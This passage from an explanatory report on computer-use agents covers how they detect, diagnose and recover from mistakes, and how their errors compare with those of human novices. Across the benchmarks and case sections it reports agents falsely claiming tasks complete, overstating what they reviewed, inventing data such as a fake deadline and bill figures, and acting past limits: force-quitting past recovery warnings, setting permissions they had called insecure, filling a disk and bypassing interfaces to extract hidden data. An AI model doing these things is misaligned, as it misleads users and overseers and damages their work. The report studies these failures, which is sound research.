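2. find the cause, which was a miscount and not, say, a typing error;
3. undo the effects, by changing the order and correcting anything else that used the number nine;
4. continue with the rest of the task.

If an agent managed each of these four steps 70% of the time, given that it had managed the ones before, it would recover from about 24% of its mistakes (0.7⁴). Perfect detection would raise that only to about 34%.

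Agents seem to spend little effort dealing with their own mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* sorted each agent's effort into 15 kinds of activity, and recovery and repair together took up less than 7% for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 spent about 3% on each. The paper counted verification separately, at 9.8%, so the 7% leaves out most routine checking. The agents failed most of the workflows, so they had plenty to repair.

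Some agents noticed a problem and submitted the work without fixing it. Others tried fixes that could have done further damage. When an unexpected prompt appeared, one agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its document-recovery warnings.

### How long do mistakes stay hidden?

CUA-Recovery, which Hu and colleagues released in October 2026, tests agents on mistakes that agents actually made, whereas most earlier tests used errors that researchers had planted. Its creators joined MyPCBench tasks into longer workflows, so that agents had to get a value from earlier in the workflow instead of from the instruction. A program completed each workflow correctly and recorded the right value at every stage. The researchers compared failed attempts with this record to look for the root cause of each, defined as the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without which it could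 still have completed the task. Human annotators checked the labels for 619 failed attempts by six agents.

In 602 of these attempts, the mistake became clear before the recording ended, with a median delay of 17 steps after the root cause. In 361 of them, it became clear only at the final step. The table shows the root causes.

| Group | Root causes and their share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
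| Planning | Invented data (9.1%), wrong scope (8.1%), misunderstood goal (3.9%) | GPT-5.5 emailed a colleague a summary of a document it had never opened, including a made-up deadline |
| Perception | Action with no useful effect (12.6%), misjudged progress (9.7%), misjudged state of a program (8.0%), misread detail (5.8%) | EvoCUA-32B thought an idle terminal was still running a command and waited 96 times in a row |
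| Execution | Wrong button or program (7.3%), missed target (6.0%), wrong text or setting (5.8%) | A Qwen model typed a post into the browser's search bar because the text box wasn't selected |
| Termination | Ran out of steps (12.7%), stopped too early (10.8%) | An agent reports success while requirements remain unmet |

These mistakes need different kinds of repair. EvoCUA-32B could have seen at any time that the terminal was idle, so it needed to reconsider its explanation of what was on the screen. GPT-5.5's email looked normal, and the agent would have had to open the document to discover that the deadline was false. Running out of steps leaves nothing to undo, so it hardly tests recovery.

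Hu and colleagues trace one hidden mistake. A user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a salad chain. At step 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 failed to open his order history. The model built on this mistake for 40 steps and then, at step 43, falsely reported that the task was complete. The harness kept only the latest 20 screenshots, so the evidence of the failed attempt had disappeared long before the end.

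At step 4, the agent could have repaired the mistake simply by trying the order history again. Hu and colleagues gave the same situation to a model they had trained on recoveries. It took over at the root-cause step, detected the error and completed the order. This was a good point to take over because the relevant screenshot was still available and the agent had not yet taken further steps based on the mistake.

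### Does noticing a mistake lead to a repair?

To test recovery more widely, Hu and colleagues replayed failed attempts up to the root cause, or to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps beyond it. They first corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes, so that each history contained a single root cause. This produced 2,250 starting states. The same agent then took over from each state, with up to 100 more steps and no warning that anything was wrong. They used a model to judge whether the agent was aware of a problem, counting any sign in its reasoning after the takeover that it suspected something was wrong with the earlier work.

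The ranges below cover the six takeover points. The last column gives each agent's pass@3 on the original MyPCBench tasks from a clean start.

| Agent | Noticed a problem | Pass@3 after takeover | Pass@3 from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
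| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% | 5.1% |

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its mistakes at any takeover point, and none completed more than 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts (pass@3). The agents that noticed the most mistakes were not the ones that recovered most often. Opus 4.8 noticed its mistakes most often at the takeover point five steps after the root cause, but it completed none of the tasks from there.

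The awareness figures are probably low partly because of the test's design. The researchers excluded takeover points that came after the mistake had become plain in the original attempt, so an agent often had to suspect a problem that wasn't clearly visible on the screen. The judge also read only the first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover. An agent that noticed the mistake ten steps later would count as unaware, even if it then repaired everything.

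Noticing helped less than one might expect. Averaged over the six agents, runs that noticed the mistake passed 15.6% of the time, and the others passed 12.2% of the time. If *a* is the share of runs that notice the mistake, the overall pass rate is

15.6*a* + 12.2(1 − *a*)

per cent. Raising *a* from a quarter to 100% would add only about 2.6 points, assuming that the newly aware runs succeeded as often as those already aware. Hu and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem but left the affected files or records unchanged, or repaired only some of them. Some of the unaware runs that passed may have discovered the mistake later. Others may have needed no real repair, for example when the original agent had merely run out of steps.

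However, these two pass rates don't fit well with the pass@3 scores. One agent passed 34.7% of aware runs and 31.1% of unaware runs. Its pass@3 should be at least as high as its average single-run pass rate, but no agent's pass@3 exceeded 25.5% at any takeover point. The single-run figures come from a final checking program, while pass@3 relies on a model that judges every criterion. A more lenient program could explain the mismatch, so the small gap between 15.6% and 12.2% is safer evidence than either rate alone.

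The strongest agents also had few failures to draw on, so Opus 4.8 supplied 139 of the 2,250 states and GPT-5.5 only 69, spread over six takeover points. Both agents noticed more mistakes at 25 steps than at 20 but completed fewer tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that a mistake's effects become easier to see as it spreads, while its cause drops out of the 20 screenshots. That is plausible, but Opus 4.8's fall in pass@3 from 7.7% to zero may reflect a single task, since one success in 13 would give 7.7%.

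The difference between the last two columns of the table, from 85.0% to about 25% at best for GPT-5.5, doesn't isolate the damage done by a mistake, because the columns use different tasks. A capable agent needs about 20 to 45 steps for most of the original MyPCBench tasks, and an estimated 85 to 150 for a typical joined workflow. The takeover states also come only from workflows that the agent had already failed, which are likely to be harder for it than average. It might fail many of them again from a clean start.

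A better control would let the agent take over at the same point, with the same number of steps left, after someone had corrected the mistake without telling it. The difference in completion rates would then measure the effect of the mistake itself. The control would also show how often the 100-step limit, rather than the mistake, kept the agent from finishing.

### Can anyone find the cause?

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study diagnosis separately. Human annotators examined 204 failed OSWorld attempts and marked the earliest step that introduced the decisive error. Two annotators working independently chose the same step 85.8% of the time, so people who can study the whole record can usually identify where an attempt went wrong.

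Finding the step where an attempt went wrong was much harder for models. On 144 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, models given the full record at once matched the human answer exactly in 21% to 24% of cases, depending on which model made the diagnosis. The researchers then built a debugging agent that works backwards from the failure, comparing the screenshots before and after each action it inspects with what the original agent intended. This raised exact matches to between 25% and 29%, and the debugger came within two steps of the human answer in 45% to 48% of cases. Its task is easier than noticing a mistake while working, because it is told that the attempt failed and can look at any screenshot.

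To see whether a diagnosis helps, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 retry the 144 tasks in two ways. In one, the harness returned the machine to a point just before the error. In the other, the agent continued from where its first 50 steps had left it.

| Help given to the agent | Restart before the error | Continue from the failed state |
|---|---|---|
| Its earlier history only | 13.89% | 12.50% |
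| Its own diagnosis | 15.28% | 13.89% |
| The debugger's diagnosis | 28.47% | 21.53% |
| The same, with notes from earlier failures | 29.86% | 25.69% |
| A person's diagnosis | 31.94% | 29.17% |

In each column, the agent completed only two more tasks with its own diagnosis than with its history alone, while the debugger's diagnosis roughly doubled the completion rate. This gain is useful because it doesn't require a better acting model. But the researchers warn that the kinds of help compared in the restarts differed in several ways. The instructions varied in form as well as content, and the debugger in the third row chose its own restart point, while the other rows used the step people had marked.

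The debugger helped almost as much as a person did, even though it usually missed the exact step where the agent went wrong. Knowing roughly where the mistake happened may be enough, or the agent may benefit from any detailed suggestion to do something different. Giving the agent a plausible but wrong diagnosis would help distinguish between these explanations.

Even when the agent was given a person's diagnosis of its error and restarted from a point before it, it completed fewer than a third of the tasks. According to a model that compared the old and new attempts, the agent corrected the original error in 75 of the 144 cases and completed the task in 46. It often repeated the mistake described in the diagnosis.

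### Is going back the right test?

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can return to an earlier state by itself, using only its normal actions. In the paper's method, RETRACE, the researchers replay successful attempts three times and keep only those that succeed every time. They choose a state partway through each attempt as the target, then have a model deliberately take one wrong action from there, or up to five in the longer version. The agent being tested has a limited number of steps to get back to the target state.

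In the earlier slide task, the target might be the moment when slides 11 and 12 are both selected. A wrong click then selects slide 3 instead. To pass, the agent must select slides 11 and 12 again. RETRACE next replays the rest of the original attempt, which opens the menu, duplicates the slides and saves the file. The agent passes if

*R* = *R*_TC × *R*_O = 1

where *R*_TC is 1 if the replay completes the task and *R*_O is 1 if the recovered screen almost exactly matches the target. The replay catches differences that the screen doesn't show, such as a changed setting in a file.

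Agents rarely went back without being asked. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the test, returned in fewer than 1% of cases on average. Bang and colleagues then showed agents the target screen and told them to restore it. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across Linux and Windows, and general models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 improved the most. The researchers conclude that these agents can recover but seldom do.

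But the first condition requires agents to stop partway through the original task, even though their instruction was still to complete it. Suppose the agent notices the wrong selection, selects slides 11 and 12 again and goes on to duplicate them. The user now has the right presentation, but RETRACE would record a failed recovery because the screen no longer matches the target and the replay would probably duplicate the slides a second time.

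The results with different step limits suggest that this happens fairly often. The table shows how often agents returned to the target in OSWorld without being asked.

| Step limit | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | EvoCUA-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.98% | 17.85% | 12.04% | 7.26% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 13.34% | 6.30% | 7.29% | 7.81% | 2.00% |
| 5 | 8.76% | 5.81% | 6.12% | 12.31% | 0.86% |
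| 10 | 6.37% | 5.15% | 5.29% | 7.82% | 1.44% |

Extra time should not make a repair harder, so Claude's rate probably fell because it fixed the problem in the first step or two and then continued with the task, which took it past the target. Bang and colleagues also compared the agents' reasoning with the instructions for going back and found little similarity. They take this as a sign that agents rarely try to recover, but an agent that repaired its work while moving forward would not mention going back either.

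The second column of Zhang and colleagues' results gives direct evidence that an agent can recover from a mistake without restarting. Given a person's diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 29.17% of tasks from the failed state, less than three points below its rate after a restart. Repairing from the failed state took longer, averaging about 46 steps against 22 after a restart. The diagnosis still raised completion much more than the restart did, at least on short OSWorld tasks, where an agent can usually correct a bad edit in place.

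RETRACE therefore undercounts recovery in general models, but its result for EvoCUA-32B may be accurate, since that model did badly on Linux even when told exactly what to restore. In a separate check with four combinations of settings, EvoCUA-32B recovered from a single wrong step in 0% to 4.4% of the Linux cases, compared with 27% to 32% for the much smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on attempts that only move forward weakens the ability to go back. That can't be the whole explanation, because EvoCUA's developers also trained it to stop and reconsider just after a mistake.

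An agent would do somewhat better if it could reliably return to an earlier point in a task. In another experiment, the researchers took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and restored the machine to an earlier state by replaying the agent's actions. Continuing from there gave better results than starting over with the same number of attempts. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, because repeated fresh starts also succeed eventually.

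The gains were much smaller when the agent had to do the restoring itself. In this test, a separate model watched for errors and chose the point to return to. The figures are completion rates on OSWorld, averaged over two runs and shown with the variation between them.

| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27 ± 0.70% | 71.81 ± 1.51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76 ± 0.64% | 41.56 ± 4.14% |
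| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25 ± 1.55% | 15.74 ± 0.65% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88 ± 4.39% | 51.55 ± 2.54% |

With only two runs, any of these differences could be due to chance. The best result came from a separate three-run test of Qwen3.5-9B, where one version of the method raised completion from 39.38% to 44.26%. Three other versions added between 0.8 and 1.7 points.

Imperfect restoration can also cause new mistakes. In one attempt, an agent that had to align some text resumed with the pointer over the alignment button and clicked it without first selecting the text. Another agent behaved as if a font menu were still open, although a terminal window covered the screen.

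### Why can't the harness simply undo the mistake?

Testers can return a virtual machine to a saved snapshot in moments. A user could do the same with an agent's own virtual machine, but this would not undo changes the agent had made elsewhere. The trophy seller would still have an order for nine, and the colleague in the GPT-5.5 example would still have an email with an invented deadline. Bang and colleagues note that full resets are often impossible on production websites and other systems that the agent's developer doesn't control.

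A reset also discards the steps the agent got right. If an agent makes a mistake at step 200 of a workflow, the harness could restore the starting snapshot and replay the first 199 actions. The replay needs no calls to the model, but it takes time and works only if every action has the same effect as before. Bang and colleagues kept only 64.4% of their candidate cases after requiring three successful replays, even though they used isolated test machines and waited ten seconds after each action. On a live website, a new advert or a reordered list could send a recorded click to the wrong place, and replaying a payment might charge the user twice.

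Undo commands take fewer resources but cover less. Ctrl+Z usually reverses an edit within one program, but it doesn't affect a copy of the file that the agent has already sent, and the program may lose its edit history when closed. A browser's Back button returns to the previous page without withdrawing a submitted form. Some harnesses go back through a direct connection to the browser, but most desktop work happens outside the browser. Bang and colleagues classify only 12.7% of OSWorld tasks as web tasks, and 21.3% of those in the Windows test they used.

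A harness can prepare for mistakes by saving a copy of each file before the agent edits it and taking a snapshot before a risky command. Actions that it can't reverse have to be checked beforehand. An agent could leave an email in the drafts folder until it has compared every figure with its source, or show the user an order before placing it. These checks take time, but without them the agent may order too many items or have to send a second email to explain a mistake in the first.

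### Does training on mistakes help?

Most training data shows an agent what to do when every earlier step has gone well. One early exception was *GUI-Reflection*, a 2025 project on phone agents. According to Hu and colleagues, it inserted errors into 8,640 successful attempts, which averaged 3.8 steps, and followed each error immediately with a reflection and a correction. Such short examples can teach an agent to press Back after opening the wrong page, but not to find a mistake it made 17 steps earlier. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) goes further by studying errors from agents' own decisions, though on short tasks.

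Hu and colleagues built their training data from longer failures. They stopped each failed attempt at several points after the root cause and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from there with a hint identifying the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, a second hint added the evidence that conflicted with that step, and a third also identified the affected data. If all of these failed, a stronger teacher model got one attempt. The researchers kept the first continuation that completed the task and removed the hint, so the model learned to recover without being told that anything was wrong. Training used the same −log *p* penalty as the click training described earlier, with *p* now the probability of the successful recovery, given the instruction and the history, including the mistake.

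The data contained 8,577 recoveries, averaging 60 steps each. To check that the data's content mattered, not just its quantity, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on the same amount of text from successful attempts at the same workflows. The first three columns of scores below are for runs that start from the original model's own failures, averaged over the six takeover points, and the last two are for runs with clean starts. Odysseys is a test of 200 tasks on live websites.

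| Training data | Noticed a problem | Partial score after takeover | Pass@3 after takeover | Pass@3 on MyPCBench | Pass@3 on Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful attempts | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recoveries helped most with ordinary tasks. It raised pass@3 on MyPCBench by 15.3 points, compared with 4.6 for training on successful attempts. The training workflows came from MyPCBench, so some of that gain may reflect familiar websites and records. Odysseys is a fairer test of transfer, and the gains there were 10.8 and 4.3 points, respectively. Agents make small mistakes even when they start from a clean state, and a model trained on many repairs may catch more of them before they lead to others.

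On the failures themselves, the model became much better at noticing problems and did more of the remaining work, but it still almost never finished a task. It completed none when it took control 20 or more steps after the root cause. A stronger starting model might gain more from the same data, since even training on successful attempts gave this one a pass@3 of only 13.8% on MyPCBench.

The skill carried over to other agents' mistakes, as in the Sweetgreen case. Across all the states from Kimi-K3's failures, the trained model had a pass@3 of 16.6% when it took over at the root cause, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3. It also did better when it took over 5 or 10 steps later, but from 15 steps onwards Kimi-K3 did better, by a wide margin at 20 steps and slightly otherwise. The training therefore helped most with recent mistakes, but half of the mistakes that became apparent took at least 17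 steps to show.

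## Do agents make the mistakes a novice would make?

People who are new to a program also miscount, click the wrong thing and carry on without noticing. If agents fail the way novices do, a user can supervise one much like a new colleague, giving it work that beginners find easy and checking where beginners usually go wrong. If agents fail differently, experience with beginners is a poor guide, and an agent may get a complicated job right and then fail at something that looks trivial.

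To closely resemble novices, agents would have to find the same tasks hard, make the same kinds of error and respond to feedback in the same way. They can match novices in one of these ways without matching them in the others. For example, a novice and an agent might both fail to format a table, the novice because they struggled to find the right menu and the agent because it clicked one row too low.

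### How much agreement would be more than chance?

If people and an agent both pass most tasks, they will get the same result on many of them by chance. Suppose people complete 70 of 100 tasks and an agent completes 80. If their failures are independent, both should succeed on about 56 tasks (0.7 × 0.8 × 100) and both should fail on about 6 (0.3 × 0.2 × 100). The table compares this with an invented case in which both tend to fail the same tasks.

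| Outcome | Unrelated failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 56 | 65 |
| Only people fail | 24 | 15 |
| Only the agent fails | 14 | 5 |
| Both fail | 6 | 15 |
| Same outcome for both | 62 | 80 |
| κ | 0 | 0.47 |

The last row is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of tasks with the same outcome and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. In the right-hand column, κ is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.47. With these success rates, κ can't exceed 0.74, because people fail ten more tasks than the agent. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used κ this way in 2020 to compare image-recognition systems with people.

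The same agent can also complete a task in one run and fail it in another. The completion rates that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report for three runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5 imply a κ of between 0.50 and 0.75 between two runs, so a κ of 0.47 between the agent and people would already be high. People vary too, so a fair comparison would also need κ between two groups of people.

### How do novices go wrong?

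Psychologists classify human errors by where they begin. Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) separates slips from mistakes. In a slip, a person intends the right action but does something else, such as pressing Delete with the wrong file selected. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) adds lapses, such as forgetting to attach a file. People tend to catch slips quickly because the result isn't what they intended, but a mistaken plan can look fine for much longer.

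Beginners mostly learn software by trying things. Carroll and Rosson, in *Paradox of the Active User* (1987), observed that people start work without reading the manual and apply habits from older tools even when those habits mislead them. Polson and Lewis proposed in 1990 that people exploring an unfamiliar program choose the control whose label most closely matches their goal. This works well for copying a slide if the command is called "Duplicate Slide", but badly if the command has an unrelated name. When the label doesn't help, beginners open one menu after another, repeat what has already failed, or ask someone.

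Prümper and colleagues observed office workers at their computers in the early 1990s and found that experts made about as many errors as novices overall. But novices made more errors from lack of knowledge, and they took longer to deal with their errors.

In an often-cited 2004 study by Ceaparu, Lazar and colleagues, people lost between a third and a half of their computer time to problems. In a 2023 study by Hertzum and Hornbæk, they lost 11% to 20%. Both figures include crashes and slow connections, so they aren't rates of user error, but they suggest that people stop to deal with problems when they meet them. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* put very little of their effort into recovery and repair, though that measure is too different from the human figures for a precise comparison.

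### Are the same tasks hard?

The students who set OSWorld's human baseline had never used the software it tests, so they were close to novices. Xie and colleagues compared them with agents on each type of software.

| Type of software | People | GPT-4 with accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 20.8% |
| Office programs | 71.8% | 3.6% |
| Browser, email and video player | 70.5% | 25.6% |
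| Code and image editors | 73.5% | 26.5% |
| Several programs together | 73.3% | 3.0% |

People did about equally well on all kinds of tasks, while GPT-4 almost always failed at tasks that involved office programs or required moving between programs. This contrast must have shrunk since 2024. Office programs account for 31.7% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 failed only 14.0% of the repaired test. Even if all its failures involved office programs, it completed more than half of the office tasks.

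In the 2024 experiments, an agent failed to remove the highlighting from a document, which takes a person a few clicks. Yet agents could write a command that recorded the processor's activity once a second for 30 seconds, or use the command line to force a frozen program to close. Many beginners wouldn't know such commands exist.

*OSWorld 2.0* similarly compares annotators' time estimates with agents' scores on long workflows. It classes a workflow as hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the credit on average. The percentages below come from the paper. The numbers of workflows are inferred from those percentages, since only one way of dividing the 108 workflows matches them.

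| Time for a skilled person | Workflows | Hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 38 | 76.3% |

Workflows that are harder for people are generally harder for agents too. The exception the paper stresses is that only 11.1% of the workflows people find easy were also easy for agents. That appears to be one workflow out of nine, too few for the percentage to be reliable. "Easy" for agents also required an average above 70%, a high threshold given that even the best configuration in the paper averaged 54.8% across all workflows. The examples are more persuasive than the percentage. A person closes a moving pop-up without thinking, or plays back an edited video to see whether it looks right, and an agent working from occasional screenshots can't reliably do either.

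Other work suggests that agents can fail on interfaces that suit people. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) started with interfaces that followed Jakob Nielsen's ten usability rules for human users. Making the state of the controls easier for agents to perceive raised Agent S3's success rate from 18% to 45%, although results varied a lot. In *ComponentBench*, the need for precise pointing was the strongest predictor of failure (a correlation of 0.44), and the need to tell similar items apart was the weakest (0.09). These correlations describe only agents, but beginners would probably show a different pattern, since they can usually hit a button once they know which one they want.

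### What happens when people and agents do the same work?

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks, which included checking attendance records, modelling share prices and designing a logo. The people were freelance professionals, three for each task, and could use any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running two models.

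At a broad level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order, but their methods differed much more. Agents did 93.8% of the work by writing code, even for slides and logos, where people mostly used design software and looked at the result as they went. At a finer level of detail, agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who wrote code and 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. Beginners rarely design a logo by writing code, so in this respect the agents were more like programmers working outside their field.

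Agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. The most worrying failures involved invented data. One task was to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, which was trivial for people. An agent that couldn't read the images made up plausible numbers and entered them in an Excel file without saying so. Another agent struggled to extract figures from company reports supplied by a user, so it used other copies it found on the web. That might do no harm with public reports, but it wouldn't work with a firm's private accounts.

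The professionals also had habits that the agents mostly lacked. They reread the instructions during long tasks, perhaps because they couldn't remember every detail, and this also protected them from false assumptions. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* would have met some of the requirements they dropped if they had done the same. The better professionals often checked intermediate results, especially when a program had produced them. Wang and colleagues saw agents sometimes check their work too, but they tended to confirm only that a file existed or wasn't empty.

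### Do agents carry on when they should stop?

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, describe a tendency that they call blind goal-directedness, meaning that an agent pursues the user's goal whether or not it is safe, possible or sensible in context. Their test, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on OSWorld's desktop, split evenly between three situations:

- the request looks harmless but the context makes it harmful, as when a file to be posted online contains a threat;
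- the request leaves out something important, such as which of two scripts to run, when one of them deletes every file;
- the request contradicts itself or can't be met, such as setting aside 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk.

Nine models from 2025 or earlier showed the tendency in 80.8% of tasks on average and completed the unwanted action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 showed the tendency least often, in 63.3% of tasks. Small models did less damage, largely because they often failed to complete the actions they attempted. An AI judge assessed both measures. On 48 attempts that people also labelled, it agreed with them 93.75% of the time, with κ of 0.82 for the tendency and 0.91 for completed actions.

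A beginner could fall into many of these traps. Someone who didn't know that 777 permissions let every user read and change a file would probably set them if asked to protect some files that way. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that 777 was insecure and recommended 700, then typed 777 anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the 20,000 GB request was unsafe and unrealistic, then went ahead because the user had asked. Neither case fits Norman's categories well. In both, the action matched the request, so it wasn't a slip, and the model had already written down what was wrong with the plan. But nobody gave the 90 tasks to people, and some people also follow instructions they think are foolish.

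The newer models in *OSWorld 2.0* still proceed despite warning signs. One agent noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space remained, then downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task anyway and filled the disk. Another published a project with a secret key still inside, a familiar mistake among beginner programmers. Across 216 attempts, agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from programs in about 14%, which few novices would know how to do. *OSWorld 2.0*'s tasks differ from BLIND-ACT's, so its results can't show whether the 80.8% rate has fallen.

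### Do newer agents still claim success when they have failed?

An agent that reports unfinished work as complete causes more trouble than one that stops, because the user has no reason to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success. On AppWorld, which tests agents on using personal apps through code, false successes made up 75.8% of failures among agents that announce when they are done. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. False successes were more common on easier tasks, because agents explored briefly and then declared the task finished.

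*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) measures how often agents wrongly declare a task complete on websites where the researchers have planted a difficulty. Four agents that read pages as text declared almost every run complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs complete, but 55% and 58% of these had failed. So roughly 36% to 38% of all their runs ended in a false claim, which is better than the other four but still poor. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and finished without checking the order, a mistake many shoppers would also make.

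Agents' misleading reports about file work are harder to excuse. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs were misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. People also falsely confirm that they have read terms and conditions, but a colleague who did the same with a client's documents would soon lose their job.

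*CodeActionBench* (2026) found some sign of improvement, though it tests agents that control robots. OpenAI's Astra wrongly claimed success on 15.0% of its failed attempts, compared with 34.2% and 26.8% for two set-ups of Claude Opus. The published percentages correspond to 3 of 20 failures for Astra, and 13 of 38 and 11 of 41 for Opus, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Agents can also make false reports after checking only part of their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work achieved. In some of these, the agent took a passed test as proof that the whole program worked, although the test had never run the relevant part. Human programmers do this too, but without human reports on the same jobs, we can't tell how much more often agents do it.

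### Which errors do agents and novices share?

*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) sorted 80 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 to use programs through the screen. In 38.7% of them, the main problem was navigating the program or finding the right control, which is where beginners get stuck. In the other 61.3%, it was carrying out the workflow. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes an error that a person would call a slip. The agent opened the right export window but was about to press Save before changing the file's name to the one the user wanted.

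The table sorts the main errors. The entries for people are based partly on everyday experience, because researchers have rarely counted these errors in people and agents together.

| Error | In agents | In people |
|---|---|---|
| Looking in the wrong menu | Common | Typical of beginners |
| Skipping a step, such as naming a file | Common | Common |
| Misreading a label or losing an earlier detail | Common on long tasks | Common, though people often look again |
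| Clicking where something used to be | Common on moving screens | Occasional |
| Inventing missing data | Several documented cases | Apparently rare in professional work |
| Reporting failed work as complete | Common | Happens, but at an unknown rate |
| Doing what one has just called unsafe | Several documented cases | Apparently rare |
| Mistyping a word | Rare | Common |
| Not knowing that a command exists | Less common | Typical of beginners |
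| Slowing down on repetitive work | Rare with scripts | Common |

People and agents can make similar errors for different reasons. A person may tap the wrong link because an advert loads and pushes the page down just before the tap. In the earlier example of a page that changes once a minute, the chance that the page changes before a person acts is about 0.4% if they react in a quarter of a second, compared with about 15% for an agent that acts ten seconds after its screenshot. The agent's error comes mostly from the delay, and a person working from ten-second-old pictures would presumably make it too.

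Agents also avoid hitting the wrong key, because the harness enters a finished string of text for them. They can still enter the wrong string, as some did in CUA-Recovery. *OS-Omni* notes that people may be slower at repetitive data entry but cope better with small changes in the interface, hidden save states and pop-up windows.

### Do they respond to feedback in the same way?

In Bai and colleagues' double-click test, people adapted to the change almost at once, while agents often kept repeating clicks that did nothing, and a notice explaining the change helped them only a little. A beginner might also click an unresponsive button several times, but would probably try something else well before the thirtieth click. In the browser tests with planted difficulties, when a task required backtracking, five of the six agents that read pages as text took more steps on failed runs than on successful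 ones, by 2.4 on average. This suggests that they tried to recover without success. Agents in RETRACE seldom went back unless told to.

Detailed help can work well. In the task with scanned bills, Wang and colleagues gave the agent a description of how a person had done it. The agent then opened the bills one at a time, extracted the figures and produced a correct spreadsheet. A similar description didn't help an agent that was stuck finding its files, probably because it already knew the procedure but couldn't carry it out. When a person collected the files instead, the agent finished the analysis. Telling Claude Opus 4 to pause and reflect before each step also cut its rate of blind goal-directedness from 63.3% to 21.1%.

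Agents may also ask for too little help. Wang and colleagues found that agents asked too few clarifying questions on users' own tasks in Computer Agent Arena. A beginner who gets stuck in an office can usually ask a colleague and will remember the answer the following week, but an agent starts its next task without the answers it got unless the harness has saved a note.

### How good is the case for each reading?

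Agents can be seen as novices because they hunt for controls, skip steps, trust confirmation messages and take shortcuts, and a good demonstration can correct these errors. Tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. On this view, inventing data is an extreme form of the bluffing that an anxious new employee might try.

The argument against comparing agents to novices is that agents combine strengths and weaknesses that beginners rarely do. Few beginners could edit a workbook's underlying code but not close a moving pop-up, or would explain why a command was dangerous while typing it. Novices also usually get visibly stuck rather than finish early with a confident report. The evidence fits this view somewhat better, especially for agents that prefer code. Users often can't tell from an agent's report where to check its work, as they could from a beginner's hesitation.

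However, no study cited here has given novices and current agents identical tasks under the same conditions and classified both groups' errors in the same way. OSWorld came closest to comparing which tasks each group finds difficult, but its published comparison is by type of software and doesn't classify the students' errors. Wang, Shao and colleagues compared how people and agents worked on identical tasks, but the people were professionals. *UXAgent* (2025) reports that people on shopping sites wander and take many steps that seem wasted, while agents aim for the shortest route to a purchase. Counting every detour as an error would therefore make people look worse than they are.

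*OS-Omni* recommends starting people and agents from the same state and scoring both with the same checks, while recording completion times and unclear instructions and excluding test-machine failures. With OSWorld's 369 tasks and the success rates in the first table, such a study could measure κ to within about ±0.11. Some of the people could also work under the same conditions as agents, using still screenshots that are ten seconds old and looking back at only the latest 20. If those people started clicking on vanished buttons and losing figures from old receipts, the working conditions would largely explain these mistakes, but invented receipts would be much harder to explain that way.

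## Do these failures show that the competence is shallow?

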